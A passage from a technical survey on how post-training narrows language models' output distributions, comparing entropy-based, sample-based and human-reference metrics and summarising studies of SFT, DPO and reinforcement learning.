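where future entropy is the total entropy of everything the model would go on to write after that token.

Suppose a model gives one token a probability of .90, with a future entropy of 10 nats, and another a probability of .10, with a future entropy of 30 nats. With α = 0.1, ordinary sharpening reduces the second token's probability only to .08, but including future entropy reduces it to .01. Tokens like the second lead a model into nonsense. If people often use the second token and continue sensibly, a large α would raise the log loss on human text, so the fitted α would be smaller.

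Cao and colleagues prove that, given accurate predictions of future entropy, this procedure brings the gap close to zero without raising log loss. It works backwards from the last token and needs a separate predictor for every combination of position and vocabulary token. For texts of 1,024 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, that is about 33 million predictors, each trained on data collected by repeated sampling. They accept that this is impractical. The theorem shows only that coherent text doesn't in principle require a loss of coverage.

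*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) develops a practical approximation that looks only a limited number of tokens ahead and uses bounds on the entropy to avoid checking most of the vocabulary. Ahmed and Singh also prove that the best setting of α doesn't raise log loss. They suggest fitting α on either held-out text or a larger model's output, but in the second case the guarantee would apply to the larger model's writing rather than to people's. Their main evidence on creative writing and summaries comes from another language model's preference judgments, which don't measure coverage of human text.

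### The branching factor

Some studies measure the entropy of generated text without comparing it with human text. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) uses the branching factor, which is e raised to the average entropy per token. Like perplexity, the branching factor can be read as a number of equally likely next tokens, but it describes the model's own text.

They drew 50 outputs per prompt from base and tuned models, on tasks that included exam questions, news and stories. Tuning reduced the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, but the reduction could be much larger at the start of an answer, for example from 12 to 1.2. These reductions compound over a text, so halving the branching factor at each of 20 tokens makes the effective number of continuations about a million times smaller.

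Yang and colleagues also found that the branching factor usually falls as a text goes on, even for base models, whereas Cao and colleagues found rising entropy. The sampling methods probably explain much of the difference. Yang and colleagues sampled each token from only the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability, which removes most of the rare tokens that lead to mistakes. Sui's figures for fiction also imply a negative gap for base models. Those tests covered only one sentence at a time, so mistakes had little chance to build up, and the sampling method may also have affected the result.

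The cutoff makes the branching factor less informative about coverage. In the sign-off example, the branching factor falls from 3.2 for the base model to 1.5 for the narrowed one when every option counts. With the 90% cutoff, it falls from 2.7 to 1.0, because "Thanks" is the only option left for the narrowed model. The cutoff exaggerates the change, and the result is the same whether "Cheers" has a probability of one in a thousand or one in a million.

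Length also complicates the comparison. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, tested newer versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma on four tasks and found a lower branching factor after tuning in all 12 comparisons. The reductions ranged from 6% for Qwen on mathematics to 82% for Gemma on completing sentences. But when Gemma 3 12B wrote stories, tuning raised the entropy of a whole story from 692 to 892 nats, even though it lowered the branching factor from 8.7 to 2.2. These figures imply that the average story grew from about 330 tokens to about 1,120. The base models' stories were shorter partly because those models often treated the request as a short text to continue and didn't write a full story.

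### The model's own text and human text

Entropy also depends on whether the context is human text or the model's own. Li and colleagues compared Llama 2 before and after RLHF, giving each model both human text and its own generated text as context. When the tuned model continued its own text, its most probable token had an average probability of nearly .9. The base model's average was well below .7 on both kinds of text.

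Another measure of uncertainty is the number of tokens to which a model gives a probability above one in 100 million. By this measure, the tuned model was slightly less certain than the base model on human text. The count reflects little of how a model divides its probability among the leading candidates. But it fell sharply when the tuned model switched from human text to its own, while the base model's count changed much less.

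How narrow the tuned model's predictions are therefore depends partly on the text it is predicting. It generates text that it can predict well, and its confidence drops on other text. Lower variety in its output doesn't fully explain this. When Li and colleagues adjusted the tuned model's sampling until its output was roughly as varied as the base model's, the base model was still less confident on its own text than the tuned model was on its own.

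A model's entropy on its own generated text can't show how well it predicts a story it would never write. For example, a model could have an entropy of 0.4 nats per token on its own stories and a log loss of 3 nats per token on human ones. Post-training could raise that loss to 4 without changing the entropy.

### Whether the lost spread was noise or coverage

A fall in entropy doesn't show which possibilities became less likely. In the example of story endings, the base model's branching factor is 35, and removing only the nonsense gives the cleaned model a branching factor of 8. Suppose tuning instead leaves the nonsense at .20, gives one human ending .768 and divides the remaining .032 evenly among the other seven. This model's branching factor is also 8, but its log loss is 4.75 nats against the cleaned model's 2.08, because it gives seven of the eight human endings very little probability.

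Cheng and colleagues argue that tuned models make better use of their remaining entropy. Across their prompts, higher entropy went with more varied meanings, and the relationship was nearly three times as strong after tuning. At the same entropy and length, however, the tuned models' outputs were less varied to begin with. The study didn't compare the outputs with human stories, so it can't show whether their remaining variety matches that of human writing.

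Some of the entropy that base models lose is noise. Cao and colleagues print samples from Qwen2.5 14B sorted by entropy. The highest-entropy samples contain strings of random characters, and those in the middle read like ordinary encyclopedia articles. The lowest include a list of invented storms and what looks like a memorised article about a television episode.

Yang and colleagues also tested the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 70B on science and mathematics questions. With a temperature of 0.6 and the 90% cutoff, the base model answered 78.0% correctly and the tuned model 78.5%. With a temperature of 1 and no cutoff, the base model's accuracy fell to 63.5% and the tuned model's to 75.9%. Much of the base model's extra spread on these questions therefore led to wrong answers.

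Even on questions with a correct answer, lower entropy doesn't necessarily mean better forecasts. Proskurina and colleagues found cases where entropy fell sharply but accuracy didn't rise. Survey questions have no correct answer, so Gemma's higher log loss on the World Values Survey after tuning means that it assigned less probability to the answers people gave.

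## Metrics computed on generated samples

Log loss, the entropy gap and the branching factor all require a model's probabilities. Companies that sell access to closed models often return only text, so outsiders have to look for narrowing in samples. Diffusion language models, which refine all the words of a text in parallel, present a similar problem because nobody can compute the exact probability they give to a text. Much of the recent testing of sample metrics comes from research on these models.

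### Two directions of error

A model can fail by omitting some of what people write or by producing text they don't write. Suppose one model ends emails with "Thanks", "Best" and "Regards" in the right proportions but never uses "Cheers", which people use 5% of the time. Another uses all four in the right proportions but prints a random string 5% of the time.

Scoring human emails under each model measures KL(q‖p), the divergence from human text to the model. It is infinite for the model that never writes "Cheers" and only 0.05 nats for the one that prints random strings. Scoring each model's emails under the human distribution and subtracting the model's own entropy gives the reverse divergence, KL(p‖q), which is 0.05 nats for the model that never writes "Cheers" and infinite for the one that prints random strings.

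Log loss on human text heavily penalizes a model for assigning low probability to text that people write, but only lightly for assigning some probability to bad text. Scores of generated text do the opposite, so they are less sensitive to narrowing, which mainly involves the first kind of error.

### Generative perplexity and token entropy

Generative perplexity is the perplexity that a fixed model, usually the old GPT-2 Large, assigns to text from the model under test. Lower is supposed to be better. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, split the underlying loss on whole texts into two parts:

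average of −ln r(text from the model) = H(p) + KL(p‖r),

where r is the scorer's distribution and H(p) is the entropy of the model under test. In log loss on human text, the entropy term is the same for every model. Here it belongs to the model under test, so narrowing can lower the score. The best possible score goes to a model that always prints the one text the scorer finds most probable.

Even a perfect scorer has this fault. If the scorer's probabilities exactly matched how people end emails, the human sign-offs would have a generative perplexity of 3.13, the base model's 3.25 and the narrowed model's 2.14. A model that always wrote "Thanks" would score best, at 2.00. A real scorer also assigns lower perplexity to text like its own. *SOL* (Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-2 Large as the scorer and measured 7.5 for GPT-2 Large's own text and 8.5 for text from the larger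 GPT-2 XL.

Researchers usually report token entropy as a safeguard. They count how often each token occurs within a sample, compute the entropy of those frequencies, and average over the samples. A low average can reveal a model that writes "the the the", but it doesn't measure how much the samples differ from one another.

Kornhardt and colleagues tested token entropy and generative perplexity on 3,000 human web texts by replacing more and more of them with copies of a single text. Token entropy stayed within 0.001 of 5.437, and generative perplexity improved from 14.1 to 8.9, while a distance that compares whole collections of texts rose sharply. Neither metric can detect the copying itself. Once every text is the same, generative perplexity is just the perplexity of that text, so copying a less predictable one could have made the score worse.

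### Preference judges

Asking people or a language model which of two texts is better doesn't rely on predictability, but it still fails to detect a lack of variety. When any metric scores texts separately and averages the scores, the average can't exceed the best text's score, so a model that always writes that text gets the top result.

Franca and Tong had four language models compare pairs of web-style texts. Three of the judges placed every deliberately incoherent generator below all the trained ones, so they are useful for detecting nonsense. But the judge that agreed best with people, Nemotron 3 Ultra, ranked a diffusion model called CoBit-M third among 12 trained generators, although CoBit-M came last of the 12 on the average of six measures of distance from human text.

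Human raters also can't tell from a single sample what kinds of text a model fails to produce. In a small study of 300 comparisons, they rated two of the models above real web text, although they saw only the first 35 words of each sample. Generative perplexity and Nemotron's preferences ranked the 12 trained models similarly, with a correlation of .90. Both seem to be reasonable measures of fluency when nobody is trying to exploit them.

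### Measures of variety

Other metrics compare samples with each other. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams (sequences of n words) in the samples divided by the total number of n-grams. "Thank you for your help" and "Many thanks for your help" together contain eight two-word sequences, six of them different, so distinct-2 is .75. Self-BLEU measures how much each sample's n-grams overlap with those of the other samples, so lower values mean more variety.

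Neither metric detects paraphrases. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) reports results on a benchmark where crowd workers wrote either five different continuations of a text or five paraphrases of one continuation. On one task, distinct-n could separate the two kinds of set with 67.5% accuracy, where guessing gives about 50%. A metric using sentence embeddings reached 81.5%.

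Embedding diversity is the average distance between all pairs of samples, usually one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The Vendi score turns the same kind of information into an effective number of different samples. A program fills a table with the similarities between all n samples, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, divides every entry by n, and computes the table's eigenvalues λ. The score is

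exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

If the samples fall into completely separate groups, each eigenvalue is one group's share of the samples. The score is 1 if all samples are identical and n if they are all unrelated.

The table shows these metrics for large samples of email sign-offs, with the distance between any two different sign-offs set to 1. The last column gives the energy distance between the generated and human samples, which is the divergence corresponding to the energy score.

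| Source of the sign-offs | Average distance between samples | Vendi score | Energy distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | .635 | 3.1 | 0 |
| Base model | .650 | 3.2 | .001 |
| Narrowed model | .183 | 1.5 | .228 |
| Even spread over the four | .750 | 4.0 | .115 |
| Four sign-offs nobody uses | .635 | 3.1 | .730 |

Both variety metrics detect the narrowed model. But they score an even spread higher than the spread people produce, and they don't distinguish human sign-offs from four that nobody uses. This is the main objection to measuring coverage by diversity. In the extreme case, a model that generates random words gets a perfect Self-BLEU score, as *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2024) notes. A fall in diversity after tuning, like a fall in entropy, may therefore be only a loss of noise.

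Poor text can also easily score well on a single variety metric. Franca and Tong built several generators that need no training. "Periodic" cycles through the 400 most common tokens and prints the same sequence every time. "Mirror" draws half a text at random from common tokens and then repeats that half. The table compares them with human web text and two trained diffusion models.

| Source | Generative perplexity | Token entropy | Self-BLEU | Energy distance |
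|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 17.1 | 5.48 | .050 | 0 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 5.32 | .051 | 0.43 |
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 5.39 | .545 | 2.39 |
| Mirror | 40.8 | 5.20 | .053 | 11.19 |
| Periodic | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.000 | 28.60 |

Periodic has the highest token entropy, although it produces only one text. Self-BLEU detects this repetition but gives Mirror almost the same score as human text. Position-wise entropy measures how much the token at each position varies across samples. It is zero for Periodic, but it does not flag Mirror because each position, taken alone, is as varied as a random draw.

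As the diffusion models CoBit-M and ELF-B took more refinement steps, the generative perplexity of their samples fell below that of human text, while the samples' energy distance from human text grew. CoBit-M's samples became more similar to each other, which raised Self-BLEU, and ELF-B repeated more words within each sample, which lowered token entropy.

### Progressive conditional surprise

Khoriaty and colleagues try to separate variety from noise without using human text as a reference. They place n responses to the same prompt one after another in a base model's context and record a_k, the base model's bits per byte on the k-th response given the earlier ones. If the responses share a theme or a template, a_k falls as k increases because the earlier responses help the base model predict the later ones. They average over random orderings and use the last value, a_n.

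Random text would keep a_n high, so they multiply it by a coherence term. If h is the average number of bits per byte for each response on its own, the score is

D = 2^(−h) × a_n.

Noise has a high h, which makes the coherence term small. Repetitive responses have a low a_n.

With Qwen2.5 3B as the base model, pure noise scored .05, a set of responses on one theme scored .09, and a coherent set with several themes scored .19. But a set of scrambled responses built on several templates scored .29, so the coherence term doesn't always keep nonsense from scoring high. On the crowd workers' task above, the metric's accuracy was 78.5%, slightly below the embedding metric's.

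They then applied it to four stages of OLMo 2 7B. They generated ten responses to each prompt from each stage and trimmed all responses to the same prompt to equal length.

| Stage | General requests (150 prompts) | Prompts chosen to test novelty (39 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | .481 | .481 |
| After supervised tuning | .329 | .369 |
| After DPO | .286 | .312 |
| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | .281 | .303 |

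The score fell at every stage on both sets. Supervised tuning caused about three quarters of the total fall on general requests and 63% on the novelty prompts. The final stage lowered it only slightly.

Some of the first drop may come from the prompt format, because the base model received the bare prompt and the other stages used a chat template. Base models also don't always answer the request, and fluent but irrelevant responses still count as diverse.

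The score also mixes similarity between responses with the predictability of each one. If earlier responses don't help the base model predict later ones, a_n equals h and the score is h × 2^(−h). This is .50 at one bit per byte and .35 at half a bit, so more predictable responses score lower even if no two are alike. The full curve helps separate these effects, because its first point involves no earlier response. On general requests, every tuned stage's curve was below the base model's from the second response onwards.

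Without human responses to the same prompts, nobody can tell whether .481 is too much variety or .281 too little.

### Validity and diversity

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, handle noise by defining a set V of valid answers. Validity is the total probability that the model gives to V. Diversity is

e^H / |V|,

where H is the entropy of the model's distribution over valid answers only, rescaled to add up to one, and |V| is the number of valid answers. Both range from 0 to 1.

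This distinguishes models that had the same entropy gap or branching factor in the earlier story-ending example. The last model in the table below puts most of its probability on one of the eight human endings but keeps the probability that the base model put on nonsense endings.

| Model | Validity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Base | .80 | 1.00 |
| Cleaned | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Narrowed | .90 | .68 |
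| Narrowed further | 1.00 | .49 |
| One main ending, with nonsense | .80 | .16 |

The definition assumes that all valid answers are equally desirable. This suits a request for a random US state but not most human writing. A model that matched the human sign-offs exactly would have a diversity of only .78, because people prefer "Thanks".

Banayeeanzade and colleagues trace the conflict between validity and diversity to two faults in next-token distributions. They call these calibration faults, though by calibration they don't mean the match between confidence and accuracy. One is a fault of order, in which some invalid tokens rank above valid ones. To find such tokens, the researchers forced a model to use each candidate token, let it finish the text with its most probable words, and had a language model judge whether the result was valid.

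After a Qwen3.5 model began a story with "In", the 42,273rd-ranked next token, "cartoons", led to a story that the judge scored 10 out of 10. The 208th-ranked token led to "Ineeded to write a story, so I did", which scored 7 and counted as invalid. A rule that keeps only the top-ranked tokens therefore can't keep the good continuation without also keeping the bad one. The judge agreed with human labels about 81% of the time, so some of the apparent mismatch between token rank and story quality is judging error.

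Small losses compound over a text. If a cutoff keeps 90% of the valid continuations at each of 50 steps, only about 0.5% of the valid texts remain reachable.

In a fault of shape, the model concentrates its probability on a few valid tokens, even if it ranks all the valid tokens above the invalid ones. Llama 3.1 8B showed this fault when asked to name a random US state. Keeping exactly as many top tokens as there were valid ones and adjusting the temperature gave perfect validity and diversity, so the model had ranked the valid tokens first. But the usual rules for choosing a cutoff didn't find the right number of tokens. Raising the temperature without a cutoff moved much of the probability to invalid answers before the states became equally likely.

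Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a limit on diversity for a simplified model in which each token's probability is a fixed fraction of that of the token ranked above it. As the required validity approaches 100%, diversity falls by at least half for every choice between valid tokens, so after ten such choices it is at most about one thousandth. Real distributions don't follow this pattern exactly, but the trade-off between validity and diversity was also worse for longer sequences in tests on random digits.

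The two faults resemble lost ranking and overconfidence, the two sources of excess log loss discussed earlier. The study covers 14 models but does not establish how much of either fault comes from post-training.

### Comparing samples with human text

Metrics that compare generated texts with a human collection can directly detect kinds of human text that a model fails to generate. Le Bronnec and colleagues measure separately whether generated texts resemble human texts and whether they cover the range of human texts. They embed 4,000 human and 4,000 generated texts and draw a ball around each embedding, just large enough to reach its fourth-nearest neighbour in the same collection. Precision is the share of generated texts that fall inside at least one ball around a human text. Recall is the share of human texts that fall inside at least one ball around a generated text.

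When Llama 2 and Mistral models continued ten-word openings of web texts, the tuned versions had higher precision and lower recall than their base models. Tuning made them write more typical text but cover less of the range of human writing. These models are old, but the result shows a change that a single combined score can hide.

Recall measures whether a kind of text appears at all, not how often. In 4,000 sign-offs, people would write "Cheers" 200 times and the narrowed model about four times, but those four could be enough for "Cheers" to count as covered. An isolated sample can also inflate either metric, because its ball must be large to reach four neighbours.

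MAUVE combines both directions in one number. A program embeds all the texts, sorts them into clusters, and calculates what share of the human texts and what share of the generated texts fall in each cluster. It then computes the KL divergence of each set of shares from various mixtures of the two, and summarises the results as a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means a perfect match. Le Bronnec and colleagues tested MAUVE with news articles on world affairs and sport as the reference. A collection with only world news got almost the same score as one that also contained business and technology articles, although the two collections differed in precision and recall.

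MAUVE scores also depend on how researchers compute them. Every model that Franca and Tong tested scored higher with 128 samples than with 1,024, and one fell from fourth to eighth place. The standard version embeds a text using only the embedding model's state at the last token, so Kornhardt and colleagues could replace tokens at the beginning without MAUVE detecting the change.

Their own metric, SOL, uses a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one collection has to move to become the other. For single numbers, this means sorting both lists and comparing them in order. Three sentences of 5, 10 and 15 words have the same average length as three sentences of 10 words, but the sorted lengths differ by 5, 0 and 5, so the distance reflects the difference in spread.

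To apply this to texts, a program runs each one through a fixed language model and keeps the internal state at every token. It projects the states onto a random direction, sorts the numbers, and combines them with random weights into one number per text. It then compares the sorted numbers for human and generated texts, and averages over many random directions and weights. SOL was lowest at sampling temperatures of about 0.9 to 1.0 and rose on either side, so it responds to text that is either too uniform or too random. In the news test, it rose both when a topic disappeared and when new ones appeared, so it doesn't show which kind of error a model makes.

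All metrics that use embeddings depend on what the embedding preserves. Franca and Tong found that four distances ranked models almost identically with the same embedding, but that changing the embedding moved one model from second place to ninth.

They also propose a test without embeddings, which fits one compression program to human text and another to generated text, then measures how many extra bits per byte each needs to encode new text from the other source. Encoding samples from ELF-M, a diffusion model, with the human-text program took only 0.050 extra bits per byte, but encoding human text with the program fitted to ELF-M's samples took 0.181. The samples resembled human text but left out much of what people write. This test is the closest sample-based equivalent of excess log loss, but the programs use at most two and a half bytes of earlier text, so they can detect missing spellings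 and short words but not missing plots.

Comparing whole collections can miss narrowing within a single context. Suppose a model always writes "Thanks" to half of its correspondents, "Best" to 30%, "Regards" to 15% and "Cheers" to 5%, while people use all four with every correspondent, in the same proportions. The totals match, so the energy distance between the two collections of sign-offs is zero. Detecting this narrowing requires several human responses to the same prompt, or a score that compares the model with a person at each point in a text.

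BrierLM, the metric from Shao and colleagues that estimates the Brier score from samples, does this. After each human opening, it draws two continuations, x₁ and x₂, and compares them with the person's, y. The score is

[x₁ = y] + [x₂ = y] − [x₁ = x₂],

where each bracket is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. A model gets 1 if either sample matches the person's text, −1 if the samples match only each other, and 0 if nothing matches. When a person writes "Best", the narrowed model writes "Thanks" twice 81% of the time and loses a point, while the base model does so 23% of the time. Over all sign-offs, the base model averages .364 and the narrowed model .137.

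BrierLM combines Brier scores for stretches of one to four tokens. It ranked checkpoints of the researchers' own models almost exactly as log loss did (rank correlation −.991). These checkpoints came from ordinary training, where most scores improve together. The agreement may be weaker after post-training, because the Brier score gives little weight to rare outcomes. The method also requires a model to continue an unfinished human text, and a chat assistant may reply to the text instead.

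## Which kinds of tuning narrow the model, and what restores coverage

Reward training with a penalty for drifting from the starting model has an exact solution that predicts which human texts should become less probable and by how much. The solution for supervised tuning doesn't depend on the starting model. Real training only approximates these solutions, so researchers also compare models after each training stage.

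### The optimum of reward training

For one prompt, let p₀(y) be the starting model's probability of a text y, r(y) the reward for that text, and β the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the distribution p that maximises

average of r(y) over text from p − β KL(p‖p₀).

The best possible distribution is

p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z, the sum of p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all texts, makes the probabilities add up to one. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) presents this as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. To prove it, rearrange the formula to express p₀ in terms of p* and substitute that into the objective, which becomes

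β ln Z − β KL(p‖p*).

The first term doesn't depend on p, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when p = p*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives an equivalent proof.

To find the effect on a genre, take minus the logarithm of p*(y)/p₀(y) and average it over the texts that people write in that genre:

excess log loss = ln Z − (mean reward of the genre's human texts)/β.

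The result is in nats per text. Since ln Z is the same for every text that could follow the prompt, the genres with the lowest reward lose the most log-probability.

Suppose a web page has the heading "Last night's match". People write a news report under it half the time and an angry fan post the other half, and the starting model assigns each a probability of one half. The reward is 1 for every report and 0 for every fan post.

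| β | Probability of a report after tuning | Excess on reports | Excess on fan posts | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .73 | −0.38 | +0.62 | +0.12 |
| 0.5 | .88 | −0.57 | +1.43 | +0.43 |
| 0.1 | .99995 | −0.69 | +9.31 | +4.31 |

The gain on reports can't exceed 0.69 nats, because their probability can at most double, but the loss on fan posts has no limit. The average excess is positive in every row because the starting model already matched what people write, so any change in its probabilities makes its predictions worse on average. When the differences between rewards are small compared with β, the average excess is roughly the variance of the rewards divided by 2β².

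Narrowing therefore comes from differences in reward between texts that people write in the same situation. If every likely continuation of the heading "Angry fan post" got the same reward, the formula would predict no excess loss, however low that reward was.

Within a text, the loss occurs at the words that change the expected reward. If a page opens with "Disgraceful", and only fan posts do, that word accounts for all 1.43 nats at β = 0.5. Averaged over a 300-token post, this is less than 0.005 nats per token, which is easy to miss.

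Reward can also sharpen a distribution without favouring a genre. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite evidence that annotators prefer answers that base models find more probable, even when the answers are equally correct. If the reward contains a term α ln p₀(y), the optimum raises p₀ to the power 1 + α/β, which is equivalent to a whole-text temperature of β/(α + β). When α equals β, the temperature is 0.5, and in the email example the probability of "Thanks" rises from the base model's .48 to .66, while that of "Cheers" falls from .06 to .01. Raising the temperature would undo this kind of narrowing, but it couldn't properly undo a shift from fan posts to reports.

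### Where real training departs from the formula

Reward training moves the model p towards the optimum p* by reducing KL(p‖p*), the reverse of the divergence that log loss measures. This reverse divergence hardly penalises a model for omitting outputs that p* includes. For example, if p* matched the way people sign off emails, a model that never wrote "Cheers" would score only 0.05β lower on the training objective.

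The penalty often measures distance from a model that has already had supervised tuning, as in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023). The total excess over the base model is then the supervised model's excess plus the amount in the formula. A strong penalty keeps the model close to its supervised version, so any narrowing that supervised tuning caused largely remains.

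Kirk and colleagues also tested whether a stronger penalty would preserve variety. When they raised β, the quality of the summaries fell, as expected, but so did their variety. According to the formula, a stronger penalty should preserve variety because it pulls the model back towards the more varied supervised version. The experiment doesn't explain the discrepancy, but it shows that the ideal optimum can be a poor guide to what an actual training run produces.

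The penalty may also matter less in practice than in the formula. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. Some recipes omit the penalty. The model that maximizes reward then writes only the highest-reward texts, and the trained model's coverage depends on when training stops and how finely the reward separates texts.

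*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse and the penalty merely opposes it. Small differences are enough. Take the two openings for letters of condolence, with rewards of 0.8 and 0.7, and Kirk and colleagues' usual β of 0.05. If the starting model uses both equally often, the optimum gives them 88% and 12%. (Reward models differ in scale, so the same β can be strict for one and loose for another.)

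Finally, developers apply rewards mostly to answers to chat prompts. The formula covers those prompts but not a bare page from a novel. Any loss in predicting that page comes from changes to weights that both tasks share.

### Supervised tuning copies the range of its data

Supervised tuning minimises log loss on demonstrations, so its optimum is the distribution of the demonstrations. If 99% of the demonstrations for "Last night's match" were news reports, a fully trained model would give fan posts a probability of 1%, an excess of 3.9 nats. If none were fan posts, the excess would be infinite, so a tuned model still gives some probability to kinds of text missing from its demonstrations only because the amount of training is limited.

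Supervised tuning can make a model forget more than reinforcement learning does, even though log loss penalises omissions heavily. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why. In supervised tuning, the loss penalises omissions from the demonstrations, and the model may take probability from its older abilities to cover them. Reinforcement learning starts from text the model already produces, so it can shift some of that text towards higher reward without changing the rest.

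Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, tested how closely a model copies the range of its data by tuning 2.5-billion-parameter models on sets of about 200,000 short stories, with each set spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics. Models tuned on fewer topics wrote stories about fewer topics. In other experiments, models that fitted their tuning data more closely wrote less varied stories. This may explain why, in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, while larger tuned models mostly wrote less varied ones.

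The same process can widen a model. Skobelev and colleagues further trained four instruction-tuned models on people's answers to three large surveys. They measured the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. For the email sign-offs, this probability is .365 for people and .817 for the narrowed model. Three of the four models started with median collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level. After training on enough human answers, all four came close to the human level on all three surveys. On solutions to programming problems, some models started too varied and others too uniform, and training moved both groups towards the human level.

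They also prove that the gap between a model's collision probability and people's is at most the square root of the KL divergence from people to the model. A model with a small divergence therefore can't be much narrower than people. The bound is useless when the divergence exceeds one nat, as it easily does for a long text. It also works in only one direction, since a model can match people's variety without matching what they write.

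### Early disputes about which stage is to blame

The essay *Mysteries of mode collapse* reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, kept answering 97 when asked for a random number, and connected this to RLHF. But OpenAI later revealed that it had made the model by supervised tuning on highly rated samples.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, then compared that model with text-davinci-003, which did go through RLHF. The RLHF model did not collapse to 97, and on some prompts the base model had the lowest entropy of the three. The post suggested that the KL penalty, which ordinary supervised tuning lacks, had kept the RLHF model's entropy close to that of its starting point.

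One commenter objected that the RLHF model would write only sentimental verse, while the supervised model readily changed topics and forms. The commenter also questioned whether entropy per token could detect this narrowing. If every story a model writes ends at a wedding party, the next word might still be as hard to guess as before, because there are many ways to describe the journey there.

The Conjecture test used only a few prompts, most of them about random numbers, and its first version compared the tuned models with the wrong base model. A later note in the post acknowledged that OpenAI's GPT-4 report showed poor calibration after RLHF. The two tuned models were also trained with different recipes, whose details were undisclosed, so the comparison could show that supervised tuning can narrow a model but not which method usually narrows it more.

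Kirk and colleagues had more control over the training. They tuned LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, then drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from the supervised and RLHF versions. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning. A measure of logical contradiction between summaries showed no meaningful difference. Initial tests on instruction following also showed none, though the metrics may not suit the longer outputs in that task. The study doesn't compare the supervised model with the base model, so it can't show how much variety supervised tuning had already removed.

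### Following one base model through several recipes

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did include the base model. They followed Olmo 3 7B through three sets of post-training stages, which they call lineages:

- Think learns from about 2.3 million worked answers by two other reasoning models, then goes through DPO and reinforcement learning.
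- Instruct starts from Think's supervised version, learns from about 2.2 million answers from more varied sources, and then goes through the same two later stages.
- RL-Zero skips supervised tuning and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

Diversity here is the average distance between the embeddings of 16 answers drawn from a model for the same prompt, measured for each prompt in 15 tasks. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

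| Lineage | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Supervised tuning caused the largest drop in both full recipes, which agrees with Khoriaty and colleagues' result for OLMo 2. DPO removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, probably because Think had little left to lose. We can't use the table to assign each method a fixed share of the drop, because the effect of a stage depends on the stages before it.

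Instruct's supervised stage started from Think and increased diversity from 38% to 62%. More varied data seems to have helped, although the result also reflects how an already narrowed model responds to more training. One base model and one training run per recipe are not enough to separate these explanations.

RL-Zero kept most of its diversity even though its reinforcement learning had no KL penalty. Each version was rewarded for something specific, such as writing a program that ran, and most of the 15 tasks were outside what its reward measured. The models trained on code rewards kept 88% of their diversity on average, and the one trained on instruction-following rewards kept 99%. But RL-Zero was a much weaker assistant. It answered 50 to 61% of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. According to a language model judge, its stories were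 about as good as the base model's, while Think's and Instruct's were preferred to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

Some of the lost variety came from mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only, less than 10% of the drop remained on HumanEval, a programming test. On mathematics, 57 to 64% remained, and on a test of following precise instructions, 83% did. Poems, stories and opinions have no correct answers, so the method can't separate lost mistakes from lost coverage there. Diversity fell by 63% on stories for both full recipes, and by 78% for Think on a collection of conversations about contested topics.

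The study measures samples, not log loss, and has no human reference. It drew all samples at a temperature of 0.6 and chose each token from only the most probable ones that together made up 95% of the probability. A tuned model that still gave some probability to unusual answers would look narrower under those settings than it is.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, controlled the data more strictly. They used supervised tuning, DPO or RLHF to train models to favour one side of a value disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. Every method made the trained side dominate the models' ordinary answers, even on topics held out of training, and made the models worse at adopting the other side on request. Longer training increased both effects, as did a weaker penalty in RLHF and DPO. Any of these methods can therefore narrow a model when the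 data is one-sided, though real post-training data is rarely this one-sided.

### Safety tuning

Safety tuning deliberately lowers the probability of harmful text. Ideally, this wouldn't harm the model's predictions of legitimate text. If 10% of the starting model's continuations of a prompt are harmful and tuning removes only those, the probability of each remaining continuation rises by a factor of 1/0.9, and its log loss falls by 0.11 nats. A rise in loss on legitimate text is collateral loss, which occurs when the reward or training data penalized or discouraged that text, or when a change meant for other text affected it.

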